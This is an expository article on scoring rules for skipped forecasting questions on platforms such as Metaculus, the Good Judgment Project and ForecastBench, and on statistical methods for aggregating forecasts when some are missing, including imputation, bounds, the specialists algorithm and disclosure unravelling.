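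Hiding an estimate deprives each forecaster of information that would have helped. Someone who wants the best number from a single system should usually show it the market price. In *AIA Forecaster*, doing so reduced the system's loss from 0.085 to 0.075 on ForecastBench's market questions, where the price alone had a loss of 0.096. Someone who already has the price and wants to improve on it may do better to hide it, since Tiwari and colleagues found that combining forecasts added about twice as much value when the models forecast independently. An organiser can get both benefits by asking for one forecast before revealing the outside estimate and another afterwards.

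An estimate is hard to hide from a system that can search the web. The same question may be open on several sites, and news articles quote betting odds. *AIA Forecaster* blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets in its tests without prices. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that human forecasts can reach a model through its training data as well as search results. A claim that the model matches human forecasters may then be circular. Hiding also works only until the crowd's forecast appears. After that, an aggregator needs a record of which forecasters had seen it, or it may count the early forecasts again each time somebody copies them.

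## How forecasting tournaments and benchmarks score skipped questions

The organisers of a forecasting contest can also assign a score to a skipped question instead of a probability. Contestants then gain by skipping whenever they expect answering to earn them a worse score. Whether the organisers average the scores or add them up also matters.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, shows that averaging scores over only the answered questions rewards choosing easy ones. It also proves that some forecasts worsen the average whatever the outcome. For example, if the average loss is 0.16, or 0.4 squared, any forecast between 40 and 60 percent will have a higher loss.

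Subtracting the crowd's loss on each question still leaves forecasters a reason to skip some questions if the organisers average the differences. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5 percent and a forecaster knows that it will not happen. Answering zero beats the crowd by only 0.05², or 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so this perfect answer would worsen their average. If the organisers add up the differences instead, answering improves the forecaster's score slightly more than skipping does.

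### The median score at the Good Judgment Project

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Five university-based research groups, including the Good Judgment Project, competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. According to participants, anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the members of their group who had answered it.

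(Brier scores in the project's papers, such as *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), are twice as large as the losses given here.)

On a yes/no question with an odd number of answers, the median score is the score of the median forecast. Higher forecasts have lower losses if the event happens and higher losses if it does not, so the middle forecast has the middle loss either way. Skipping therefore had the same effect as submitting the group's median forecast without seeing it. Answering was worthwhile only for a forecaster who expected to beat that forecast, and a hard question could be a good choice if the others were likely to find it even harder.

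The median forecast of a group usually beats most of its members. A participant who skipped every question could therefore have outscored most of those who answered, unless the organisers required a minimum number of answers. A later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, had 1,085 users and 398 questions. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, report that users of their platform had to make at least five forecasts a week. For the days before a user's first forecast on a question, the scorers entered the median score. When a competing system gave no forecast, they entered equal probabilities for all the outcomes, which usually score much worse than the median.

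### A score of zero on Metaculus

Metaculus gives a skipped tournament question a Peer score of 0 and ranks contestants by the sum of their scores, so skipping leaves a contestant's total unchanged. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else who forecast the question. That average includes some very poor forecasts, which the log score penalizes heavily. The site's Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, has a positive Peer score.

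To compare this with the median rule, suppose three forecasters have given the event in the running example probabilities of 10, 22 and 60 percent, and a fourth is deciding what to do. The table shows what the fourth can expect if the right probability is 25 percent.

| Choice | Brier loss under the median rule (lower is better) | Peer score on Metaculus (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 25 percent | 0.1875 | +11.6 |
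| Answer 22 percent | 0.1884 | +11.3 |
| Answer 10 percent | 0.2100 | +2.3 |
| Skip the question | 0.1884 | 0 |

A poorly informed forecaster who would answer 10 percent can expect a better score by skipping under the median rule, but by answering on Metaculus. The rules differ here because the forecast of 60 percent lowers the other forecasters' average score without moving the median. If that forecast had been 25 percent, an answer of 10 percent would have an expected Peer score of −6.1, and skipping would be better under both rules.

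Copying also scores better than skipping on Metaculus. The average of the three forecasts is just under 31 percent, and submitting it would earn 26 points if the event happened and 6 if it did not. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under the Brier loss, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should likewise submit the crowd's average instead of skipping it.

The prize money gives contestants another reason to answer. Anyone whose Peer scores add up to a negative number gets nothing, and Metaculus sets everyone else's share in proportion to the square of their total. Someone who answers twice as many questions as another contestant, equally well, therefore earns about four times as much.

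Squaring also rewards risk. Suppose a contestant has S points, and answering one more question would change this by μ points on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Answering raises the expected square of the total by

2Sμ + μ² + σ².

For a forecaster with 100 points, an answer that loses 5 points on average but has a standard deviation of 40 raises the expected square of the score by 625, so it is worth giving. For a forecaster with 1,000 points, the same answer lowers the expected square by 8,375. This fits Metaculus's description of its method as essentially proper for tournaments with enough independent questions.

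Prizes for only the top few places have a similar effect. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 other participants, Sempere and Lawsen found that a perfect forecaster could raise the chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5 to 17.3 percent by distorting two forecasts. The gain from distorting a single forecast shrank considerably after about ten questions. Someone who is already well ahead may have the opposite incentive, to skip the last few questions and protect their total.

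The site's Baseline score makes skipping much less attractive. It gives 0 points to a forecast of 50 percent, so anyone whose belief differs from 50 percent can expect a positive score from answering. For example, a forecaster who knows only that the base rate is 10 percent can expect 53 points for forecasting 10 percent.

On Metaculus, a forecaster's score also depends on how long each forecast stands. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and the forecaster starts on the second. Their daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. The first day counts as 0 because they had no forecast, so waiting is a way of skipping part of a question. A forecaster who expects to score above 0 therefore does better by starting at once.

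### Questions that end early

Scores that depend on time can fail in a less obvious way. Sempere and Lawsen examined the relative score on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and on other platforms that use the same software. These sites averaged the difference between a forecaster's loss and the crowd's over the days on which the forecaster had a forecast, then multiplied the result by the share of the question's days on which the forecaster had one. But if a question ended early, the sites counted only the days up to that point.

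Suppose a question can stay open for 52 weeks, and there is a 10 percent chance that the event happens at the end of the second week and closes the question. If it does not happen then, it never will, and everyone can safely say 0 percent for the remaining 50 weeks. A forecaster has to choose a probability x for the first two weeks.

1. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, and the forecaster's loss is (1 − x)².
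2. If it does not, the two weeks are only 2/52 of the question's life, and the loss is (2/52)x².
3. The expected loss is therefore 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9(2/52)x².
4. This is lowest when x = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74 percent.

The rule is improper because it gives the first two weeks far more weight when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10 percent should therefore report 74 percent, which cuts the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's loss does not help, because the forecaster cannot affect that loss.

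It can also drive honest forecasters away. If everyone else reports 74 percent, a forecaster who reports 10 percent can expect to score 0.056 worse than the crowd, while one who waits until the third week gets a relative score of 0. The honest forecaster would therefore do best to stay silent for the first two weeks, the only time the outcome is uncertain.

Metaculus avoids this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled end of the question as 0. The first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the question resolves early, so the best report is again 10 percent.

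Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's probabilities were too high at the start, as the theory predicts. Sempere and Lawsen do not think forecasters did this deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence.

### Coverage on ForecastBench

ForecastBench originally required an answer to every question and used the crowd's latest forecast for any market question an entrant skipped. According to Dominus, by August 2026 an entrant had to answer 95 percent of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the scorer entered a forecast of 50 percent for any it skipped.

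The original rule favoured entrants that had nothing to add to the market. It replaced a blank with the market price on the due date, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt, so skipping a question was better than copying the prompt's price. Now a blank has a loss of 0.25. If an entrant copied the prompt's prices but left a random 5 percent of market questions blank, its score on market questions would fall from 70.9 to about 69.5 on the benchmark's index. It would lose less by skipping questions with prices near 50 percent, but the coverage requirement limits how many it can skip.

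The change probably makes little difference at the top of the leaderboard. In their original paper, Karger and colleagues noted that the best models gave valid forecasts on every question.

The benchmark still uses the due-date price's loss to measure how difficult each resolved market question was. Dominus found that a reference entry called the "Imputed Forecaster" has exactly that price as its forecast on every one of these questions.

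### Forecasters who answered different questions

A coverage requirement makes two entrants comparable only if they received the same questions. ForecastBench releases new questions every two weeks, and models enter and leave over the years. Bastani and colleagues explain that the plain Brier loss worked well while everyone forecast the same questions but broke down once they did not. They therefore adjust it:

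adjusted loss = Brier loss − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

A market question's difficulty is the market's own loss on that question. For questions from datasets, a statistical model treats each loss as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question's difficulty, and estimates all these numbers together.

Suppose one forecaster has a Brier loss of 0.03 on an easy question, where the market's loss was 0.02, and another has a loss of 0.22 on a hard question, where the market's was 0.24. The first forecaster looks far better on plain Brier loss. Subtracting the market's loss to adjust for difficulty gives 0.01 and −0.02, which puts the second forecaster ahead by 0.03.

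The Forecasting Research Institute tested this adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports the correlation between each score's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.91 for the adjusted loss, 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 for the plain Brier loss. The adjustment clearly helps, though the exact figures depend on how the simulated forecasters behaved.

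Subtracting the market's loss is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market does not depend on the difficulty of the question, and real forecasters may not meet that condition. In 423,396 forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's loss rose by 0.1, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. Grouping the questions by price, without using their outcomes, showed a similar pattern. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was near 50 percent. An entrant free to choose its questions could therefore improve its adjusted score by picking those on which the market was unsure, whereas a plain average rewards picking those on which the market was confident. The human superforecasters do not seem to have benefited, since correcting for their mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179 relative to the market.

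Some comparisons are also indirect. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues compared them through other models that shared questions with each. They acknowledge that this makes the ranking less certain, and Good Judgment later criticized the comparison as "extrapolated, not head-to-head."

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the adjusted loss into a 100-point Brier Index. The conversion uses the average difficulty of all the questions, so a forecaster's index can change without any new forecasts, and scores from different dates are not comparable. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions became harder.

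Subtracting a question's difficulty preserves the incentive to be honest, but converting the loss into an index may not. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the forecast's distance from the outcome in percentage points. The informed system, which believes 25 percent, would expect an index of 62.5 for an honest answer and 75 for reporting zero. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the index is not automatically proper, but says this does not affect the ranking. Entrants with lower average losses always have higher indices, because the benchmark averages the losses before converting them.

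Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe another correction used in research on human forecasters, the standardized Brier score. It subtracts the group's average loss on a question from the forecaster's loss, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's losses. This works well for studying past forecasts but could distort new ones, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. With the forecasts of 10, 22 and 60 percent from the earlier example, the standard deviation is 0.27 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. A fourth forecaster who believes the probability is 25 percent would get the best expected score by reporting about 16 percent.

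Item response models, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT, go further by estimating each person's ability together with the properties of each question, including how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. An easy question may separate two poor forecasters but not two good ones. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues applied such a model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that its ability estimates correlated strongly with the forecasters' Brier scores. This kind of correction is therefore likely to matter most for people who answered few questions, or unusual ones.

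### Question choice as a sign of skill

These corrections try to remove the effect of which questions people answered, but that choice can also be evidence of forecasting ability. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones. Adding data on question choice to an item response model provided information about ability that the forecasts alone did not.

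Skipping impossible questions, which have no correct answer, may also be a sign of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein include how often a person does this in their list of more than 40 possible indicators of forecasting ability. They stress that such relationships are correlations. For example, answering more questions may improve a person's forecasts, or people interested in world events may forecast both more often and more accurately.

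The scoring rule also affects what we can infer from a skipped question. Under the median rule, a skip suggests that the forecaster did not expect to beat the group. On Metaculus, where copying the crowd would have earned points, it may only mean that the forecaster had no time. The website can also influence which questions people skip. The platform that Benjamin and colleagues built put unpopular questions, and those a user seemed likely to answer, at the top of the list and hid questions that already had too many forecasts.

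Merkle and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could give people new incentives to participate. But if forecasters knew that answering more questions would raise their estimated ability, weak forecasters could also answer more, and the number of answers would be a weaker indicator of skill.

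## Combining forecasts when some are missing

When a forecaster skips a question, people who average forecasts can leave that forecaster out or fill in a number by a stated rule, which statisticians call imputation. Leaving someone out gives the same result as filling in the average of those who answered, as with the three hurricane forecasts for Miami, so it is no more cautious, even though it adds no invented data. Anyone who drops absent forecasters therefore assumes that their beliefs would have averaged the same as everyone else's. Whether this is reasonable depends on why they are absent.

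### Why forecasts go missing

Statisticians distinguish three cases, following work by Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Data are *missing completely at random* if whether a forecast is missing is unrelated to its value, the forecaster or the question, as when a server fault deletes one forecast in ten at random. The average of the remaining forecasts is less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

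Data are confusingly called *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the aggregator can observe. Suppose ten specialists each give an event a 20 percent chance and ten generalists each give it 40 percent, so the average is 30 percent. If only five of the generalists answer, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, the average of the 15 answers is 26.7 percent. The aggregator can correct this by averaging each group separately and giving the two averages equal weight, which brings the result back to 30 percent.

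Data are *not missing at random* if whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything the aggregator can observe. An abstention is then evidence about what the forecaster believes. This happens when forecasters abstain because their belief falls in an abstention band around the default, or when they deliberately hide what they believe.

The aggregator cannot tell which case applies from the available forecasts alone, because the missing forecasts are the ones needed to decide. It needs other information, such as the rules for abstaining or the reasons forecasters give.

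### Five forecasters, two answers

Suppose five forecasters believe that the probability of an event is 10, 12, 15, 40 and 60 percent, respectively. The base rate is 10 percent, and forecasters stay silent if their belief is within five percentage points of it. The first three say nothing, so the aggregator receives only 40 and 60.

| Treatment of the three silent forecasters | Average |
|---|---|
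| Use their real beliefs | 27.4 percent |
| Drop them | 50 percent |
| Fill in 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Fill in the base rate, 10 percent | 26 percent |
| Allow any belief from 0 to 100 percent | 20 to 80 percent |
| Allow any belief from 5 to 15 percent, as the rule implies | 23 to 29 percent |

Dropping the forecasters who declined to give a probability nearly doubles the average, because the rule removed only low forecasts. If 27.4 percent is the right probability, a forecast of 50 percent adds 0.051 to the expected Brier loss, while a forecast of 26 percent adds 0.0002. Filling in 50 percent for the missing forecasts gives the same result as dropping them only because 40 and 60 average 50. If the two answers had been 30 and 50 percent, dropping would have given 40 percent and filling in would have given 46 percent.

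The base rate is a good filler here because these forecasters were silent precisely when their estimates were close to it. If a server fault had deleted three forecasts at random, the best guess for each would have been 50 percent, the average of the two that remained, and filling in the base rate of 10 percent would have made the result much too low. The filler has to match the reason the forecast is missing. A forecaster who had nothing to add to a market price should count as agreeing with it, and one whose connection failed should count as an average forecaster of their kind.

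If the two who answered know something the others don't, the right probability could be well above 27.4 percent, the average of all five beliefs. But an aggregator who wants to give those two extra weight should do so deliberately, not just because the others didn't answer.

Using the median doesn't solve the problem either. The median of all five beliefs is 15 percent, but the median of the two answers is 50 percent.

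### Bounds on the average

The two ranges in the table come from an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data. The aggregator works out the lowest and highest averages that the missing values could produce. Let s be the share of forecasts that are missing, M the average of the rest, and L and U the lowest and highest values a missing forecast could have. The average must then lie between

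(1 − s)M + sL and (1 − s)M + sU.

With no information about the silent forecasters, L is 0 and U is 100, so the width of the range in percentage points equals the percentage of forecasts that are missing. If three of five are missing, the range is 60 points wide. Publishing the rule for silence raises L to 5 and lowers U to 15, which narrows the range to 6 points without anyone having to reveal a probability.

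A range for the group's average can be enough for a decision. Someone who can prevent a 100,000-dollar loss for 35,000 dollars should pay if the probability of the loss is above 35 percent. If they trust the group's average, they can decide not to pay when the range is 23 to 29 percent, but they can't decide when it is 20 to 80 percent, because that range includes 35.

An aggregator can also make an assumption between "silent forecasters are like the rest" and "silent forecasters could believe anything". Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, do this for US wage data by limiting the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distributions of the missing and observed values. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that lie at or below the same number. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if every value in one group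 is below every value in the other.

In a large-crowd version of the example, 60 percent of forecasters are silent and the rest are evenly split between forecasts of 40 and 60 percent. If the distance between the distributions of silent beliefs and stated forecasts is at most 0.1, the average for the whole crowd is between 46.4 and 53.6 percent. The average stays above 35 percent if the distance is below about 0.42. The aggregator can then consider whether a larger distance is plausible. With the five forecasters, the distance was the largest possible because every silent belief was below both stated forecasts.

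### Carrying an old forecast forward

When a survey asks the same question repeatedly, the aggregator can fill a gap with the forecaster's previous answer. This assumes the forecaster would not have changed their mind, which can be wrong even when there is no news. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives an event a 40 percent chance of happening by the end of the year and thinks it is equally likely to happen at any time. If it hasn't happened by 1 October, their probability should have fallen to 12 percent, but an aggregator that carries the January forecast forward would still enter 40 percent.

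Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, derives a method that allows for such changes. It assumes that economists form each new forecast by combining their previous one with a new signal, such as a data release:

new forecast = α × previous forecast + (1 − α) × signal.

The weight α is larger when new signals are noisy compared with the previous forecast. If the group's average follows the same equation, and each person's signal differs from the average signal only by unpredictable noise, subtracting one equation from the other gives the best guess for a missing forecast:

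new forecast − new average = α × (previous forecast − previous average).

A forecaster who was above the average will probably still be above it, but by less. Suppose a forecaster predicted growth of 3 percent last quarter, when the average forecast was 2 percent. This quarter the forecaster is absent, and the average has dropped to 1 percent. If α is 0.6, the method fills in 1.6 percent. Carrying the old forecast forward would give 3 percent, and using the group's average would give 1 percent.

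Bürgi compared the methods on forecasts of US economic growth by 75 participants in a Bloomberg survey from 2002 to 2015. Each of 100 simulations deleted a random 10 percent of the responses, filled the gaps by each method, and compared the results with the real forecasts. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared difference) in percentage points of growth.

| Filler | Growth in the current quarter | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
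|---|---|---|---|
| Same person's previous forecast | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Average of the forecasters who answered | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Forecast of the most similar forecaster | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bürgi's method | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Carrying the previous forecast forward did worst for the current quarter but beat the average for growth two quarters ahead, presumably because opinions about the more distant future change less between surveys.

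The table makes Bürgi's method look somewhat better than it is. The method needs a recent forecast from the same person, so it left about 60 of 227 gaps empty. When Bürgi filled these with the group's average, the typical errors rose to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19, only a little better than using the average for every gap. The method that uses the most similar forecaster left 139 gaps empty, because that forecaster was often missing too. Filling those with the average raised its errors to between 0.25 and 0.28, worse than using the average for every gap.

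A forecaster missing from one survey has sometimes answered another. At least 31 of the Bloomberg forecasters seem to have also taken part in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. From 2009 on, taking the closest match from either survey was the most accurate way to fill gaps for the current quarter. Bürgi recommends checking other surveys before using a statistical method.

Filling in missing forecasts with more accurate values did not clearly improve the combined forecasts. Bürgi used the first 40 quarters to set up five ways of combining the forecasts and the last 10 to test them. Only one pairing of filler and method gave an error significantly different from that of filling gaps with the average, even at the lenient 10 percent level. With only ten quarters, the test could have missed a useful improvement.

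These simulations deleted forecasts at random, so they show how well each method works when forecasters' silence is unrelated to their beliefs. In a second test, Bürgi kept the survey's real pattern of gaps but assigned forecasts to it at random, which again removed any such relation. His method still came closest to the true values. Neither test could detect the kind of error that raised the average from 27.4 to 50 percent in the five-forecaster example.

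### Filling each gap several times

Filling in missing forecasts can make a group look more united than it is. The five forecasters' real beliefs have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the aggregator enters 50 percent for the three who gave no number, the standard deviation drops to 6, and a reader might conclude that the group largely agrees.

Multiple imputation can avoid this. The aggregator fills every gap with a random draw from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this several times. The final estimate is the average of the results, and the differences between them show how much uncertainty the gaps cause. In the example, the aggregator could draw each unreported probability uniformly between 5 and 15 percent. The group's average would then be about 26 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

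The method measures only the uncertainty within the model that generates the draws. If the aggregator drew values similar to the two visible forecasts, the result would be close to 50 percent, and its margin of error would not show that anything was wrong.

Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2021), in *Improving the Computation of Brier Scores for Evaluating Expert-Elicited Judgements*, tested multiple imputation on data from the IARPA tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. They wanted to recover each participant's Brier score, not the group's forecast. They took six people who had answered the same 31 questions, deleted 10 or 25 percent of the 186 forecasts, and compared the scores with and without the deleted data. They repeated this 1,000 times for each percentage.

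The model estimates a missing forecast from the participant's usual level and other people's forecasts on the same question. If a participant's forecasts average 30 percent, five points above the group's average, and the others give an event a 2 percent chance, the model would put the missing forecast at about 7 percent. Filling in the participant's own average would give 30 percent regardless of the question.

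Multiple imputation came closest to the true scores at both percentages of missing forecasts, by a statistically significant margin. With 10 percent missing, filling each gap once, with either the participant's own average or a single draw from the model, was not significantly better than ignoring the gaps.

Because people may skip hard questions, the researchers also tried removing forecasts more often from questions with high Brier losses. Multiple imputation again did best. This problem is milder than the one in the five-forecaster example, because a question that is hard for one person is usually hard for others, so the remaining forecasts help the model estimate the missing ones. They are a poor guide when each person's silence depends on their own belief. Dharmarathne and colleagues also caution that their data may have happened to suit the method, and that careless imputation can make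 results worse.

### Surveys whose members change

Real panels have far more gaps than these experiments. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts of the US economy every quarter since 1968. According to Bürgi, almost 450 people contributed in its first 210 quarters, but they gave only 19 forecasts each on average. In 2020, 49 people gave 151 forecasts out of a possible 196.

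Absences also tend to last. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) estimates that a regular participant has an 84 percent chance of answering a survey after answering the previous one, but only a 41 percent chance after missing it. An occasional participant who misses a survey has a 97 percent chance of missing the next. A forecast that an aggregator carries forward may therefore be several quarters out of date.

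When the group of forecasters changes, the average can move in the opposite direction to the forecasts of those who remain. Suppose three economists forecast inflation of 2, 2 and 4 percent, an average of 2.67. Next quarter the first two raise their forecasts to 2.3 and 2.7, and the third doesn't answer. The average falls to 2.5, although both remaining economists expect higher inflation than before. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warn against reading changes in such averages as changes of opinion. They recommend following individual forecasters or, if an average is necessary, keeping the same forecasters in it throughout.

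They also suggest a way to keep the third economist in the calculation. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, explains that the method assumes absent forecasters changed their forecasts by amounts within the range seen among those who answered both times. In the example, the third forecast must then have risen by between 0.3 and 0.7 points, so the average rose by between 0.43 and 0.57. Clements points out that this range may be too narrow if forecasters who answer only some surveys differ systematically from the rest.

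The changes in membership would be harmless if new members came at random from a stable population and if taking part had nothing to do with what people believed. Engelberg and colleagues knew of no evidence for these assumptions. Clements mentions a study that found fewer people responded to a similar European survey when the economic outlook was more uncertain, possibly because forecasting then takes more work. An aggregator can tell that a period is uncertain, but not whether the people who dropped out were more pessimistic than those who stayed.

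Clements studied the US survey from 1991 to 2014, when on average 39 people answered each quarter and between one and two of them were new. Newcomers gave less accurate probabilities for inflation, but not for economic growth. People about to leave also seemed worse at forecasting inflation, though this was no longer clear after allowing for lasting differences between individuals. Capistrán and Timmermann found very little evidence that people leave after forecasting badly. An aggregator therefore can't assume that those who remain are the best forecasters.

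Gaps also make it harder to give good forecasters more weight. The usual statistical methods estimate the weights from past errors, so they need a group of people who all answered the same surveys. When Capistrán and Timmermann simulated a panel with realistic gaps, they could not find a suitable group in about a third of the periods and had to use the simple average. In real forecasts of 14 economic variables, the simple average beat most of the elaborate methods. One of these methods, which used a statistical model to fill in missing past forecasts, did slightly better than the average in most of the simulations but worse on the real data.

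A simple correction worked better. Capistrán and Timmermann adjusted the average to

a + b × (average forecast),

where a and b come from comparing past averages with what happened. When they used this correction only if it improved the fit enough to justify the two extra numbers, it had lower errors than the simple average for close to half of the variables.

Such a correction might also help when silence is informative. If forecasters with low probabilities always stay silent, the average of the others will be consistently too high, and the aggregator can eventually estimate by how much from the outcomes. It doesn't need to know why people were silent, but the correction will fail if their reasons change.

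### Weighting forecasters who are often absent

Another way to learn weights doesn't require forecasters to have answered the same questions. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studies forecasters who answer only some questions and calls them specialists. A specialist is "awake" on the questions they answer and "asleep" on the rest. In one example, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, each specialist looks for a certain word and makes a prediction only if the article contains it.

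Each of N specialists starts with a weight of 1/N. For a yes/no question and the log score, the algorithm works as follows.

1. The pool's forecast q is the weighted average of the forecasts from the specialists who are awake.
2. If the event happens, the aggregator multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by x/q, where x is that specialist's forecast. If it does not happen, the multiplier is (1 − x)/(1 − q).
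3. The weights of the sleeping specialists stay the same.

A specialist who agreed with the pool would have x = q, and so a multiplier of 1. Leaving an absent specialist's weight unchanged therefore treats them as if they had agreed with the pool. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, call this the "abstention trick" and credit it to Chernov and Vovk, whose *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) uses the pool's own loss as the benchmark for every specialist who gives a forecast. With this trick, the pool's forecast and the filled-in values depend on each other, but the weighted average of the forecasts given is the only number consistent with both.

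In the five-forecaster example, everyone starts with a weight of 0.2, and the pool's forecast is 50 percent. If the event happens, the weight of the forecaster who said 60 percent rises to 0.24, and the weight of the one who said 40 percent falls to 0.16. The three silent forecasters keep their 0.2, so the weights still add up to 1.

The algorithm guarantees that, over all the questions a given specialist answers, the pool's total log score is at most ln N lower than that specialist's.

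1. When the specialist answers, the logarithm of their weight changes by ln(x/q) or ln((1 − x)/(1 − q)), which is their log score minus the pool's.
2. When they are silent, it does not change.
3. The total change therefore equals the specialist's lead over the pool on the questions they answered.
4. The weight starts at 1/N and can never exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most ln N.

With five forecasters, ln N is 1.61. If one of them answers 100 questions, the pool's average loss on those questions can exceed that forecaster's by at most 0.016. This limit holds whatever the outcomes are and whatever determines who answers. A similar algorithm works for the Brier loss, with a maximum total shortfall of 2 ln N.

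The pool can also score nearly as well as a team of specialists who take turns, even if the aggregator doesn't know in advance who is on the team. If the team has k of the N specialists and exactly one member is awake for each question, the pool's total log score is at most k ln(N/k) below the team's. For a team of five among 50 specialists, that is 11.5, or about 0.01 per question over 1,000 questions.

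Mourtada and Maillard extend the method to panels that new forecasters keep joining. How far the pool can fall behind a newcomer depends on when they joined and how many others joined with them, and only slightly on how long the contest lasts. If someone joins with two others at the hundredth question, the pool's log score can be at most 7.8 behind that newcomer's by the thousandth.

Researchers still use the specialists algorithm. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), the aggregator leaves out temperature forecasters in conditions where they are not expected to do well. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a version of the algorithm for a theoretical problem in machine learning. Even this method needs a default, so the learner gives a fixed answer when every specialist abstains.

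The guarantee compares the pool with each specialist only on the questions that specialist answered, so the pool's forecast can still be wrong when silence is informative. In the five-forecaster example, the algorithm still forecasts 50 percent because it treats the three silent forecasters, who believe 10 to 15 percent, as agreeing with the other two.

An aggregator who knows why they are silent can do better by entering 10 percent for each of them and treating them as awake. The pool's forecast is then 26 percent. If the event doesn't happen, each silent forecaster's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.24, and if it does, the weight falls to 0.08. The guarantee then also covers the questions on which they were silent, with the base rate counting as their forecast.

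## What others infer from silence, and whether the uninformed can be induced to abstain

An aggregator who knows the rule that determines when forecasters stay silent can estimate what the silent ones believe. Most readers don't know the rule and must guess why someone gave no answer. If that person would have gained by revealing good news, a sensible reader will suspect that the news is bad.

### Unravelling

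Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic version of this argument in 1981, about people who can prove what they know but don't have to. Suppose students' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every student wants a college to think their score is high.

1. If the college treats a missing score as average, 50, every student above 50 submits theirs.
2. The students who stay silent now average 25. Once the college treats a missing score as 25, those between 25 and 50 submit too.
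3. The average of the silent falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only students with the lowest possible score have nothing to gain by submitting.

Economists call this unravelling. At the end of it, the college knows practically every score without having required any.

The same reasoning can work against an operator who hides a probability. In the running example, the market price is 22 percent and the informed system believes 25. Suppose its operator will lose money if the event happens and is about to buy contracts as insurance, so it wants a low price whatever the system believes. Traders know this, and they think the system is equally likely to have arrived at 10, 25 or 31 percent, which average 22. An operator whose system had arrived at 10 percent would publish the number and the evidence for it, to bring the price down. When the operator stays silent, traders therefore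 infer that the system arrived at 25 or 31, and the price rises to 28. The operator would have paid less for its contracts if it had published the 25 percent.

This inference works only if traders can check the evidence. If any operator could announce 10 percent without proof, traders would ignore the announcement. The operator must also gain from moving the price in only one direction. A speculator who buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high wants to hide both good and bad news, so traders can't tell from the silence which it is.

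The unravelling can stop early if people dislike disclosing. If submitting a score is as unpleasant for a student as losing 5 points, students who score below 10 stay silent. Their average is 5, so a student with a score of 10 would gain 5 points by submitting, which only just makes up for the unpleasantness.

Real ignorance can have a much larger effect. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, some people have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose a quarter of the students never took the test and would have averaged 50. The others now submit only scores above 33.3. Half of the silent students then have no score, and the other half have low scores that average 16.7, so a college that knows these proportions and averages treats a missing score as 33.3. Even if only 1 percent of students had no score, those who scored below about 9 could benefit from withholding their scores.

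Forecasting systems often have nothing to add to a market price, so Dye's case is probably the usual one. Suppose traders think there is a 50 percent chance that the system has no probability of its own, and that 22 percent is still the best estimate if it has none. Silence then moves the price only to 24.4 percent, so an operator whose system puts the probability at 25 percent gets a lower price by saying nothing. Operators can hide what they know because traders can't tell their silence from that of operators whose systems have nothing to report.

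### Test-optional admissions

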